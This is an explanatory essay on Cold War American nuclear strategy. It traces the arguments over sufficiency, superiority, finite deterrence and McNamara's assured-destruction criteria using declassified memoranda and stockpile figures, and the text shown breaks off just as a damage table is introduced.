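# How Much Is Enough? Sufficiency and Superiority in Cold War Nuclear Strategy, and What the Dispute Predicts for State AI Aims

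## What did "enough" and "superiority" mean in nuclear strategy?

Nuclear strategy is the study of how many nuclear weapons a state should own, what it should threaten with them, and when, if ever, it should fire them. During the Cold War (late 1940s to 1991), the United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. From the late 1950s on, American officials argued about how many were enough.

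In the American debate, supporters of sufficiency held that the United States should build only the nuclear forces a stated purpose required, even if the Soviet Union had more. Others wanted superiority, meaning forces better or larger than the Soviet ones by a margin that would matter in a war or a crisis. A third term, parity, means rough equality between the two sides' long-range forces.

Sufficiency and superiority differ in what would count as a reason to stop adding weapons, not simply in how many weapons they call for. In 1950 the United States had about 300 warheads and the Soviet Union about five, so the United States was superior with an arsenal that was tiny by later standards. Sufficiency can also justify a very large force if the force's purpose is demanding enough.

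### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. President John F. Kennedy gave an official American version in his 1961 budget message, which the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) called one of the most authoritative statements of the policy. He said American arms had to be adequate to deter any deliberate attack "on the United States or our allies". The United States would do this by making clear to an aggressor that "sufficient retaliatory forces will be able to survive a first strike", get through his defences and inflict unacceptable losses.

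A first strike is an attack meant to disarm the rival before it fires, and a second strike is retaliation with the forces that survive. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation with close ties to the Air Force, built his best-known argument on this difference. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written shortly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, Wohlstetter (1958) complained that Americans were treating the contest as a matter of matching Soviet bombers and rockets. He argued that matching did not guarantee deterrence, because one outmoded bomb from an obsolete bomber might destroy a great many supersonic jets and missiles. Deterrence depended on the ability to strike back in spite of an attack. *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, a contribution to the same debate in Air & Space Forces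 Magazine, added that exposed weapons might suggest an intent to strike first if they were not backed by a very strong second-strike capability.

Strategists also sort nuclear threats by target. Counterforce means aiming at the rival's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons, and countervalue means aiming at its cities and industry. A first strike meant to disarm the rival has to be counterforce. The threat of a second strike can deter even if it is aimed only at countervalue targets. These are large, fixed and comparatively few, so people who wanted a small force tended to focus on cities.

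Counterforce can also reduce the harm to one's own country if deterrence fails, because an enemy missile destroyed on the ground never arrives. Reducing that harm is called damage limitation, whether it is done by destroying enemy weapons, by missile defence or by civil defence such as fallout shelters. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* argued for it on the grounds that war might come by miscalculation, or that new technology might undo the deterrent, and that an ability to fight could then make a significant difference even if the country did not escape unharmed. But Glenn Kent, then an Air Force brigadier general, spent most of a year comparing every means of limiting damage, from offensive weapons to shelters. His main conclusion, according to his memoir *Thinking About America's Defense*, was that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment by spending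 less on a larger attack.

If that is right, each country stays exposed to the other whatever it buys. Milne (2017) examines whether nuclear rivals see this "mutual vulnerability" as inescapable. One long-term option described in the dissertation is to accept that the balance will probably endure and seek only a secure second strike, which is roughly what advocates of sufficiency recommended. Damage limitation is an attempt to escape mutual vulnerability, at least in part.

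Kennedy's phrase "or our allies" also made it harder to decide how much was enough. Using nuclear threats to protect allies as well as one's own territory is called extended deterrence. A threat to retaliate for an attack on West Germany is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for the destruction of New York, because carrying it out could lead the Soviet Union to destroy New York. Wohlstetter reported that the allies had already begun to fear that Soviet missiles had made the United States unable or unwilling to retaliate on their behalf. A force large enough to protect the United States might therefore be too small to protect its allies, and there was no obvious way to calculate how much larger it needed to be.

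### The forces and the people who argued over them

The United States and the Soviet Union each had three kinds of strategic, or long-range, nuclear forces: bombers, land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) defines a strategic bomber as an aircraft with an operating radius of more than 2,500 nautical miles, and an intercontinental ballistic missile as one with a range of roughly 3,000 to 8,000 nautical miles.

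These forces differ in how they would fare under attack. Bombers are easy to destroy on a runway, but they can take off on warning and still turn back. Land missiles can sit in hardened shelters, but their locations are fixed. A submarine at sea is hard to find and hard to communicate with. The two countries also kept very different shares of their forces ready. Norris and Cochran estimate that the United States had about two-thirds of its operational strategic forces on alert during the Cold War, including nearly all its land missiles, 60 percent of its submarines and 30 percent of its bombers. The Soviet Union had more than 80 percent of its land missiles on alert, but only 15 to 20 percent of its missile submarines at sea at any time and no bombers on alert.

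In Washington, the president decided what force to ask for and Congress voted the money. The Secretary of Defense ranked between the president and the military services. Robert McNamara, who took the post in 1961, brought in civilian systems analysts to compare alternative forces by what each would accomplish for its cost. Some came from RAND, and all sides in the dispute took much of their vocabulary from its studies.

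The Air Force owned the bombers and land missiles and the Navy owned the submarines, so deciding how many weapons were enough also meant deciding which service would get them. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) gives examples of what officers in each service wanted. General Thomas Power, who headed the Air Force's Strategic Air Command from 1957 to 1964, spoke of a requirement for 10,000 Minuteman land missiles and gave Kennedy that figure in person. Some naval officers in 1958 talked of 100 submarines for the Polaris missile; the Navy ended up with 41. The Army had no strategic missiles, but Lieutenant General James Gavin told a congressional committee in 1956 and 1957 that it needed 151,000 nuclear weapons, 106,000 of them for the battlefield. Norris thinks that all the force goals of the period were arbitrary, including those that officials presented to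 Congress as exact requirements. The spread of the requests gives his view some support, though a debatable number is not necessarily arbitrary.

### The stockpiles

The table gives total warheads, including short-range battlefield weapons, which were mostly outside the argument over strategic forces. The figures for 1955 to 1985 come from Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*. From 1965 on, its American numbers agree with the official ones in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), which also supplies the American number for 1991.

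| Year | United States | Soviet Union (estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,144 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,235 |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 38,582 |
| 1991 | 19,008 | about 30,000 |

The table's Soviet figures are less reliable than its American ones because Moscow published almost nothing. In 1993 the Russian minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, said that the stockpile had been 45,000 in 1986, well above the table's figure for 1985. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that the world total peaked in 1986 at about 70,300, which is consistent with a Soviet arsenal of that size. The uncertainty doesn't change the broad pattern, in which the United States led by about five to one in 1965 and the Soviet Union had the larger stockpile in 1985.

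In 1980, an American official could honestly claim that the United States was either ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons or behind it, depending on the measure. According to Defense Department figures that Norris and Cochran reproduce, the United States had 9,200 strategic warheads that January and the Soviet Union had 6,000, though Norris and Cochran think both numbers are too low. The total American stockpile that year was 24,104 warheads, and the Soviet one was roughly 30,000. The National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) noted that the Soviet Union was also well ahead in explosive power in the later part of the Cold War.

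### Threshold, relative and open-ended goals

Suppose the United States has x weapons and the Soviet Union has y, and both agree on what to count. A goal for x can take several forms. Whether an arms race can end depends more on the form of the goal than on the number.

A threshold goal is one that a country meets once it reaches a fixed level T. If both countries have such a goal, they want

x ≥ T and y ≥ T.

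Both sides can be satisfied at once. If T = 500, both can stop at 500, and if one goes on to 5,000, the other still has the 500 it needs. McNamara's assured destruction was a goal of this kind. It required the ability to destroy a stated share of Soviet population and industry after absorbing a surprise attack.

A relative goal refers to the rival, for example being ahead by a margin m, where m is greater than zero. If both countries want this, they want

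x ≥ y + m and y ≥ x + m.

Adding the two lines gives x + y ≥ x + y + 2m, or 0 ≥ 2m, which is false for any positive margin m. So if both countries want a lead, at least one must be dissatisfied, however many weapons exist and however small the margin. If one wants a lead and the other wants only its T, both can be satisfied.

Parity is the special case in which m is zero. Both countries can then be content, but only when x = y, whether each has 100 weapons or 30,000. Parity is also fragile, because a country that cannot count the other's weapons exactly, and wants to be sure of not falling behind, will add an allowance for error. If both do so, the allowance has the same effect as a positive m, and their goals cannot both be met even though both sincerely want equality.

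An open-ended goal, such as "as large a lead as possible" or "as many as Congress will pay for", has no level at which it counts as met. Norris found that the Air Force never proposed an exact goal for its land missiles; its statements ranged from several hundred to many thousands. A country with an open-ended goal may stop building because of a budget or a treaty, but not because it has reached the goal.

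### Why a second-strike threshold is not a fixed number

A second-strike goal sets a threshold for the number of weapons that survive an attack and reach their targets, and the rival can affect that number. Sufficiency is therefore a less obvious basis for a truce than it looks on this account.

The journalist Richard Rovere had remarked that even if the Soviets had ten thousand missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood at ten separate points, in shelters that could withstand anything short of the bomb crater itself, the chance of any one surviving was on the order of one in a million. The case is extreme, since it gives the attacker a thousand missiles for each bomber. But it shows that ten weapons may have no deterrent value if they are unlikely to survive an attack.

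Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force, and survival was only one of them. The force had to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the air and missile defences, and destroy the target despite any shelters. If each weapon has an independent 80 percent chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles, about a third of the force gets through, so a country that wants to deliver 100 weapons needs about 300. At 60 percent, it needs nearly 1,300. The rival can change most of these odds, and it can also build shelters that raise the number of weapons needed per target. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might destroy half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000. Strong blast shelters would raise the number to about 60, and deep rock shelters to more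 than a thousand.

The effect on the inequalities is easiest to see with survival alone. Let each attacking weapon destroy, on average, k of the other side's weapons. If each country wants T survivors after the other has fired everything it has at the other's forces, they want

x − ky ≥ T and y − kx ≥ T.

Adding these gives (1 − k)(x + y) ≥ 2T. When k is less than one, both countries can be satisfied, and the smallest equal forces that achieve this are T/(1 − k) weapons each. For T = 100, that is 125 weapons each if k is 0.2, 200 if k is 0.5, and 1,000 if k is 0.9. When k reaches one, two countries that each want only a secure retaliatory force cannot both be satisfied, just as two countries that each want to be ahead cannot.

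Much therefore depends on k, which varies with technology and with where a country puts its weapons. It is high when many bombers share a base, or when one missile carries several warheads that it can aim at separate targets. In Wohlstetter's figures, a Soviet missile costing about $16 million might eliminate an unprotected bomber squadron costing half a billion. Even after allowing for misses, the ratio was ten to one or better in the attacker's favour. No country could reach safety by "brute numbers" at that rate. Against submarines in the open ocean, k is close to zero, so a threshold does behave like a fixed number. Wohlstetter granted that Polaris submarines had a particular advantage in surviving, but he doubted that orders would reach them and that their small warheads could defeat shelters.

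People could accept all of this and still draw different conclusions. Wohlstetter concluded that it called for hard choices about basing, operations and defence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary on his essay, endorsed the principle that only what is left after an attack can deter, and inferred that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal". A planner who doesn't know how accurate the other side's missiles are, or how many it will have in five years, has to guess both k and y, and a cautious planner will guess high. A second-strike threshold can therefore require a force as large as superiority would.

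### Timeline

- 1949–1953: The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb in 1949; by 1953, according to Vaynman and Williams (2005), both countries have hydrogen bombs.
- 1961: Kennedy becomes president and McNamara Secretary of Defense.
- 1967: The American stockpile peaks at 31,255 warheads.
- 1969: President Richard Nixon declares sufficiency to be the American standard.
- 1986: The world total peaks at about 70,300 warheads.
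- 1991: The Soviet Union dissolves.

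## What was the case for a small deterrent, and why did Washington reject it?

Between 1957 and 1961, a group of senior American naval officers argued that the United States could deter the Soviet Union with a few hundred missiles on submarines. They believed that the Polaris submarine, then under development, would survive a surprise attack. Commander Paul Backus coined the term "finite deterrence" for this idea in a prize-winning essay in early 1959, though others called it "minimum deterrence". Its most powerful advocate was Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations. He and his staff argued much of the case in secret papers, which Burr (2009) published in declassified form in *How Much is Enough?*.

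### The Navy's argument

Rear Admiral Roy Johnson ran the office that planned the Navy's long-range objectives. In *Preliminary Views on POLARIS in Relation to Recent Events* (October 1957), written three weeks after Sputnik, he told Burke that invulnerability was the essential requirement for the country's ultimate deterrent. He could see no way for the Soviet Union to defeat a well-handled force of submarines carrying missiles with a range of 1,200 miles or more, unless it seized large stretches of the North Atlantic and Mediterranean coasts. Soviet forces might detect some submarines in transit, but he doubted they could keep track of them.

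In the U.S. Navy's *Dope* (1960), an issue of the newsletter he sent to his admirals, Burke conceded that an enemy might sink any one submarine. By "invulnerable" he meant that nobody could sink the whole fleet at once. An enemy with enough missiles could, however, destroy every fixed missile site together. Concrete would protect the sites only until Soviet missiles became accurate, which Burke thought was just a matter of time.

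If most of the weapons would survive, the Navy could ask how many had to reach their targets. In December 1957, Johnson answered in the U.S. Navy's *Adaptation of the National Military Posture to the era of Nuclear Parity* that rather few would be enough. Burr quotes its estimate that the first ten weapons delivered would cause a quarter as many casualties as the first hundred. Each of the first ten would therefore cause, on average, three times as many casualties as each of the next ninety, presumably because the first ones would go to the largest cities. Johnson also proposed a ceiling of 30 percent casualties in the chosen cities, beyond which he considered further destruction of the population militarily wasteful. He cared far more about certainty than about the size of the attack, and would rather have had a force sure to deliver a tenth, or even a hundredth, of what the Strategic Air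 Command could then deliver than a larger one that might not survive a surprise attack.

The officers also thought that such a force would be safer in a crisis. In the U.S. Navy's *Views on Adequacy of U.S. Deterrent/Retaliatory Forces* (1959), Burke pointed out that a president with signs, but not proof, of incoming Soviet missiles would face a dilemma. If he waited, he might lose the American missiles whose locations the enemy knew, but if he fired and the signs were false, he would have started a devastating war. Submarines would let him wait because they could still retaliate after an attack. Johnson expected the Soviet Union to build invulnerable forces too and welcomed this, because neither side would then gain by striking first.

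Burke's most distinctive argument was for targeting the control centres of the Soviet government and Communist Party, and the industry that supported them, because these made up a finite list. The number of Soviet military targets had no ultimate limit, he wrote, and some of them might be decoys. A force that had to cover each new missile site would grow with the Soviet force. The Navy's finite list gave it a threshold goal, at least on paper.

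Burke thought that about 40 submarines with 16 missiles each, or 640 missiles, would be enough. *POLARIS* (Haskins, 1960), a note compiled for the National Security Council, records that Eisenhower's budget director, Maurice Stans, told the council in August 1959 about a briefing on a similar plan. It called for 45 submarines, with 29 deployed at all times, and would cost $7 to 8 billion, plus $350 million a year to operate. The briefers had said the fleet could destroy 232 targets, which was "sufficient to destroy all of Russia". At 16 missiles each, 29 submarines carry 464 missiles, or two per target, so half the missiles could fail or be lost with their submarines and still leave one for each target. Stans had asked why, if Polaris could do this job, the country needed other long-range missiles, the Strategic Air Command's bombers and overseas bases, and was told that this was someone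 else's problem.

Burke himself wanted to keep both bombers and land missiles, so that a Soviet breakthrough against one kind of force would not disable them all, but he wanted many fewer land missiles than the Air Force was asking for. He also had support outside the Navy. Gerard Smith, who directed policy planning at the State Department, recommended a smaller force and a "finite" target list to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in January 1959. Smith hoped the savings would pay for conventional forces, which he thought the United States would need for the wars it was more likely to fight.

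### The objections

Albert Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen wrote the most thorough critique of minimum deterrence, in a 1959 RAND study of American military objectives. They took ten million Soviet dead, about a twentieth of the population, as the kind of damage its supporters had in mind. The Soviet Union had lost more than twice that many people in the Second World War and recovered. Burke answered this comparison by arguing that the wartime losses had come over many months, and that the Kremlin would not knowingly invite even one 500-kiloton warhead on Moscow.

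But Wohlstetter and Rowen had a better argument, that deterrence depends on how the risk of striking first compares with the risk of waiting. In a bad enough crisis, Soviet leaders might think it very likely that the United States was about to strike first and kill as many as 150 million people. Striking first and losing ten million to retaliation might then seem less dangerous than waiting. To be safe, the United States had to threaten many times ten million deaths with high confidence.

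This is a serious point, though it applies less to a country with only the force the Navy wanted. A few hundred missiles aimed at cities cannot disarm the Soviet Union, so American leaders would have little reason to strike first and Soviet leaders would have less reason to fear an attack. Counterforce weapons increase that fear, and Wohlstetter and Rowen admitted that any attempt to contain the catastrophe "also in some degree, invites it". They judged the added danger tolerable because a resourceful Soviet Union could kill some 40 or 50 million Americans even after an American first strike, and no president would risk that lightly.

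They also doubted that mobility was enough to protect a small force. They called Polaris extremely promising, but argued that an enemy could concentrate its efforts on a small fleet, tracking submarines in advance or sinking them after their first launch revealed their position. The submarines would also need orders, and the political leaders and their means of getting information and passing on decisions could not all go to sea.

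Their remaining argument was about what would happen if deterrence failed. They imagined the Soviet Union starting a war in 1963 by miscalculation, with a poorly coordinated attack. Without counterforce or effective defences, as many as 160 million Americans might die. Better protection for the bombers and missiles, a modest counterforce capability and shelters for the air defences might reduce this to 60 million. Adding fallout shelters for the population might reduce it to about 30 million. If anyone asked what the difference was between 60 and 160 million dead, they wrote, the only answer was "100 million".

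The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which carried out studies for the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the military services), was much less hopeful about limiting damage in its fiftieth report, WSEG-50, finished in December 1960. Colonel Benjamin Chapla sent the summary to McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, in *Memorandum from Col. Chapla to Bundy, March 31* (1961). The analysts looked at 1964 to 1967 and made assumptions that favoured counterforce, namely that the United States would strike first and could find and destroy 90 percent of the Soviet Union's fixed missile sites. Without protective measures, more than 75 percent of Americans would still die, unless the Soviet Union neglected to build either mobile missiles or missiles that it could launch on warning. Missile defences and shelters would help, but the Soviet Union could answer them with more missiles and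 with cluster warheads. Wohlstetter and Rowen had assumed an earlier date and a clumsier attack, so WSEG-50 does not quite contradict them, but it suggests that any benefit from counterforce would shrink as Soviet forces improved.

WSEG-50 largely agreed with the Navy about submarines. It expected Polaris to be relatively invulnerable unless the Soviet Union made significant advances in anti-submarine warfare and deployed very extensive forces for it. It also found that the United States could keep a strong retaliatory force for less than the services' programmes would cost. But it raised the same concern about command as Wohlstetter. The president might have 15 minutes' warning of a land-missile attack and none of a submarine attack, and a relatively small number of missiles could destroy the few protected command posts.

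Burr reports that WSEG-50 also found minimum deterrence inadequate because the threat was not credible enough. The summary does not use the term, but it describes the same difficulty Wohlstetter had raised, that the allies were losing faith in American retaliation against the most likely kinds of Soviet aggression.

Lieutenant General David Burchinal, an Air Force planner, put this more harshly in a January 1961 speech, calling a target list limited to cities and industry an "open strategic invitation" to Soviet aggression against allies. He said finite deterrence was only part of a strategy.

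Burke had asserted in 1959 that an attack on NATO would inevitably bring the same retaliation as an attack on the United States, but the allies doubted this. Johnson had given a better answer in December 1957, when he wrote that once both sides could deter each other, the United States and its allies could not rely on nuclear threats to prevent peripheral conflicts and must greatly strengthen their conventional forces. The WSEG-50 analysts recommended much the same. Counterforce could offer the allies more only if using it let the United States escape devastating retaliation, which the analysts thought unlikely.

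There was also a legal and moral objection to aiming at cities. As Burr notes, it conflicts with the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians as such. Air Force officers saw that they could use this to embarrass the Navy. In March 1959 an aide sent General Thomas White, the Air Force Chief of Staff, a copy of Burke's *CNO Personal Letter No. 5* (1958), which made the case for Polaris. The aide added that he had requested a search of the Navy's statements from 1949, when the services had quarrelled over the B-36 bomber, for a quotation condemning the Air Force's "inhuman and indiscriminate bombing of cities".

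Burke replied that "the objective is not the people" but the control structure and industry they operated. This is hard to reconcile with Johnson's paper, which measured the success of an attack by the percentage of city-dwellers it killed or injured. Burke's stronger argument was that the Air Force's plans would kill more people, because large weapons bursting at ground level on military targets would spread fallout widely. The Air Force's preferred war plan also included cities, so the objection to attacking them was no reason to choose the larger force.

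### How the proposal lost

While these arguments went on in secret, the public worried about a "missile gap". After Sputnik, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have enough intercontinental missiles to destroy the Strategic Air Command on the ground. In December 1957 the Washington Post added to the alarm with a story on the secret Gaither report. The headline, quoted in *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise*, described the country as in "grave peril". Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, accused the Eisenhower administration of falling behind, and Kennedy made the same charge in his 1960 presidential campaign.

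Burr calls the fears of a Soviet missile lead exaggerated, and Burke was not alarmed even on the assumption that the lead was real. He told his admirals not to compare missile with missile, because American bombers, carriers and other forces were spread around the world and an attacker could not surprise them all. He was concerned with whether enough of those forces would survive, while the public argued about which side was ahead. Eisenhower disliked excessive forces, but he was unsure what the Soviet Union could do, and supported both Polaris and a large force of Minuteman land missiles. Kennedy and Symington also strongly favoured Polaris, and neither wanted to restrict the Strategic Air Command. The submarines were therefore added to the Air Force's programme, although Burke had wanted them to replace much of it.

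The Navy then lost the dispute over targets. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SIOP 62 Brief* (1961), on 12 February 1960 Eisenhower approved an "optimum-mix" target system that combined military and urban targets. He wanted at least 75 percent assurance of delivering a weapon to the release point for each target. Choosing a mixed list already ruled out finite deterrence as the basis of the war plan.

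In August Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates proposed that the commander of the Strategic Air Command also direct a new joint staff, which would write the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) for all American strategic forces. Burke had kept the Polaris submarines under naval command, and he wanted the Joint Chiefs to draw up the target list. *Admiral Burke's Conversation with Secretary Franke* (1960) records his complaints to the Secretary of the Navy. In the passages Burr quotes, Burke predicted a big list and a "tremendous" number of weapons, and said that the naval officers on the new staff would have no more influence than a bug encased in plastic. Eisenhower sided with Gates. One practical reason was that the services had not coordinated their targeting well and the Joint Chiefs' staff lacked the capacity to write a detailed plan. The first SIOP assigned more than 3,200 weapons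 to over a thousand targets.

In January 1961, Rear Admiral George Miller proposed moving nuclear striking forces from American territory to the oceans. His Navy colleagues agreed with much of his reasoning but feared that the proposal would look parochial, and one of them, Thomas Moorer, thought the Air Force "too entrenched" for such a shift in funding. Burke, the strongest advocate of finite deterrence, retired that summer, though he probably could not have saved the idea, given what he had already lost under Eisenhower. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, also supported it, but he had much less influence than McNamara, who rejected it in September.

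Each side had an interest in its own conclusions. Johnson had suggested in 1957 that money for Polaris might come from rival deterrent programmes that had "lost their promise". He had also advised against putting the missile on a planned aircraft carrier, partly because people might ask why a smaller, cheaper ship couldn't do the job. RAND worked closely with the Air Force, which Wohlstetter and Rowen expected to keep the major role in general war. These interests are a reason to read the arguments carefully, but they don't show that any of the arguments was wrong.

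The objections seem strong enough to defeat the claim that a Polaris fleet, with little else, would meet American needs, but they did not establish a need for 3,200 weapons. Wohlstetter and Rowen wanted more protected missiles, but they put relatively more emphasis on communications, command posts and basing. WSEG-50 argued that the problem of the allies called for local forces. Damage limitation was the main argument for a much longer target list, and WSEG-50 had given reasons to doubt that it would work. If the studies had settled the matter, Washington would have become more sceptical of counterforce as well as of finite deterrence. Instead, the war plan was overwhelmingly counterforce. The Air Force's institutional strength probably explains that better than the arguments do, with honest uncertainty about Soviet forces also playing a part.

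### Later proposals

Bundy returned to the question in "To Cap the Volcano", a 1969 Foreign Affairs article published after he had left the White House. *Reducing U.S. and Soviet nuclear arsenals* (Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel, 1985) quotes a passage in which he complained that think-tank analysts who set acceptable losses in the tens of millions were living in an unreal world. Real political leaders, he wrote, would regard one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder, and "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history". He gave no force size, but his argument implies that even Johnson's ten delivered weapons would deter. Wohlstetter and Rowen's argument about comparative risks is still a possible reply, because leaders who expect to be attacked anyway would not see peace as the alternative to losing ten cities.

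Others revived the Navy's design more directly. In 1970 the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vulnerable Homelands* proposed that both countries keep their deterrents at sea, so that neither would have reason to attack the other's land forces. The cities would be hostages, and reconnaissance satellites would check compliance. McNamara also changed his mind, writing in 1986 that 500 or fewer warheads were sufficient for deterrence. He recalled learning that the Navy had proposed such a plan in 1958 and 1959.

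Harold Feiveson, Richard Ullman and Frank von Hippel, all at Princeton University, made a more detailed proposal. Each superpower would keep 2,000 warheads, about a tenth of what it had in 1985, and give up all its battlefield nuclear weapons. Land-based missiles would carry 500 of the warheads, submarine missiles another 500, and 200 bombers the remaining 1,000.

They measured the result in equivalent megatons, which compare a weapon's blast area with that of a one-megaton weapon. Blast area grows roughly as the two-thirds power of explosive yield, so a 100-kiloton warhead counts as

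0.1^(2/3) ≈ 0.2

equivalent megatons. The whole force comes to about 400. They estimated that 50 would destroy about half the urban area of the Soviet Union by blast and fire, and that about half the warheads would survive a first strike. That leaves roughly four times what is needed for this level of destruction.

Feiveson and colleagues deliberately included a margin to answer the common objection that a surprise attack, a technical breakthrough or a few hidden weapons could upset a balance between small arsenals. Even if one side secretly doubled its strategic weapons, they argued, it could not escape retaliation. Their plan also replaced missiles carrying several warheads with single-warhead missiles, so that an attacker would have to use more than one missile warhead to destroy each land-based missile. They argued that extended deterrence, the protection of allies, had always depended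 on each side's willingness to risk nuclear war and would still do so with 2,000 warheads apiece. They acknowledged that a few hundred warheads might still disable the American command system, that mobile missiles and sea-launched cruise missiles would be hard to count, and that Britain, France and China would probably have to limit their own forces.

In 2009 Robert Norris, Hans Kristensen and Ivan Oelrich proposed a different version in *From Counterforce to Minimal Deterrence*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists and the Natural Resources Defense Council. As Burr describes it, they would aim very low-yield weapons at power plants, oil refineries and transport centres, threatening a modern economy while killing far fewer people than existing plans would. This answers the law-of-war objection more directly than Burke ever did, though the loss of electricity and fuel would also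 kill people, more slowly. They chose a force of bombers and land-based missiles and eliminated the submarines. Jan Lodal and Ivo Daalder, also writing about deep cuts, had preferred a deterrent based mainly on submarines. Burke would presumably have agreed with Lodal and Daalder, since a small force at known locations is the easiest for a rival to destroy in a first strike.

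## How did McNamara's Pentagon turn "enough" into a number?

Each year Robert McNamara justified the nuclear forces he wanted in a Draft Presidential Memorandum, a paper that set out the alternatives, their costs and what each could destroy. One of the first, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, reached the White House in late September 1961. In it, McNamara placed his recommended force between two extremes and gave reasons for rejecting both.

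McNamara objected to the first extreme, minimum deterrence, for two reasons familiar from the dispute with the Navy. He argued that a force that could only destroy cities could not limit the damage if deterrence failed, and that it would do less to deter attacks on allies.

The other extreme was a "full first strike capability", a force so large and effective that the Soviet Union could not do severe damage to the United States after an American attack. McNamara thought this almost certainly infeasible. In a sudden attack, the United States had no prospect of destroying Soviet missile submarines at sea or enough of a large force of protected and dispersed land missiles, and the Soviet Union could defeat the attempt at relatively low cost. Trying might also provoke an arms race, because Soviet leaders would probably find their position intolerable, and it would use up money that the forces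 in Europe and other theatres needed.

### The 1967 comparison

These arguments ruled out the extremes but left a wide range between them. To choose a force within that range, McNamara's staff compared his programme with the one the Air Force and Navy had proposed. His would cost $31 billion over five years, and theirs about $10 billion more. By 1967 the services' programme would include 2,600 Minuteman land missiles, while he wanted 1,000.

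The staff assumed a well-executed Soviet surprise attack on American forces at their normal peacetime alert, followed by American retaliation. They estimated the percentage of each kind of target that each force would destroy, using optimistic, median and pessimistic assumptions about American weapon performance. "Soft" sites have little protection against blast, and "hard" sites have a lot.

| Target, 1967 | Median: McNamara | Median: services | Pessimistic: McNamara | Pessimistic: services |
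|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban-industrial floor space | 79% | 79% | 68% | 68% |
| Bomber bases | 94% | 99% | 81% | 99% |
| Support airfields | 72% | 96% | 7% | 78% |
| Soft intercontinental missile sites | 82% | 97% | 43% | 97% |
| Hard intercontinental missile sites | 7% | 25% | 1% | 5% |

McNamara concluded that the services' larger force ran into strongly diminishing returns and gave "very little in terms of target destruction". He was clearly right about cities. In the median case, the larger force would deliver 3,320 megatons instead of 1,726 but destroy no more floor space. This was presumably because weapons were assigned to cities first. Cities made up only 200 of the 1,350 to 2,200 places on the target list, so either force could cover them and have weapons left for other targets.

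McNamara overstated his case on military targets. The services' force would raise the expected destruction of hard missile sites from 7 to 25 percent. He allowed for 400 to 1,100 such sites. If there were 750, the services' force would destroy about 135 more, but more than 560 would remain, enough to devastate the United States. The differences were much larger in the pessimistic case, especially for soft missile sites and airfields. He thought that case relatively improbable but had included it to see what would happen if everything went badly.

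Whether a force is enough therefore depends on the target list. The same $10 billion was worth nothing for destroying cities but quite a lot for destroying missiles, and anyone with the second aim would have wanted to spend more, since three-quarters of the hard missile sites would still be standing. Those sites were the longest entry on the list and also the most speculative. McNamara included hundreds of them because protecting its missiles would be a logical choice for the Soviet Union, although he had no evidence that it was doing so.

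General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force Chief of Staff, had already attacked an earlier draft. In his *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961), he argued that the United States needed to be able to strike first if it had unequivocal warning of an attack, and that such a force was infeasible "only if we choose to regard it as such". He also complained that the staff had exaggerated the Soviet threat, particularly how well future Soviet missiles could destroy American ones. This complaint was consistent with wanting more missiles, because a weaker Soviet force makes a disarming attack more feasible and so strengthens the case for counterforce, even though it reduces what a retaliatory force needs.

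### From a target list to a percentage

In 1963 McNamara began to justify the U.S. nuclear force by "assured destruction", the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a society after absorbing a surprise attack. He called this "the very essence of the whole deterrence concept" in his 1967 *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*. Applying the standard required numbers, which changed several times.

*Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (1963), by the budget director, Kermit Gordon, summarises the November 1963 version. That version required the ability to destroy 150 cities, 30 percent of the Soviet population (68 million people), 50 percent of industrial capacity, and the government and military control centres.

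A year later McNamara lowered the population figure and raised the industrial one. In the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces* (December 1964), he told President Lyndon Johnson that nobody could say precisely how much destruction was necessary. But he thought it reasonable to assume that the loss of "say, 25 percent" of the population and more than two-thirds of industry would destroy the Soviet Union as a national society. Once the United States could inflict that much damage, any further offensive weapons would have to be justified by their ability to limit damage to the United States.

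The numbers then fell again. In their 1971 book, two of McNamara's analysts, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, gave the standard as 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry. In a passage quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, they described it as a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense" and accepted by the president and Congress. Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011), by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, treats the change as a small downward adjustment from 25–30 percent of the population and two-thirds of industry. This is roughly right for the population figure, but the industrial figure had risen before it fell.

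### The damage curve

The 1964 memorandum included estimates of the damage that various numbers of one-megaton warheads would do if they arrived on Soviet cities. The staff assumed a Soviet population of 240 million in 1970, with little protection against fallout. The last two columns of the table below show the added damage per extra warhead at each step.

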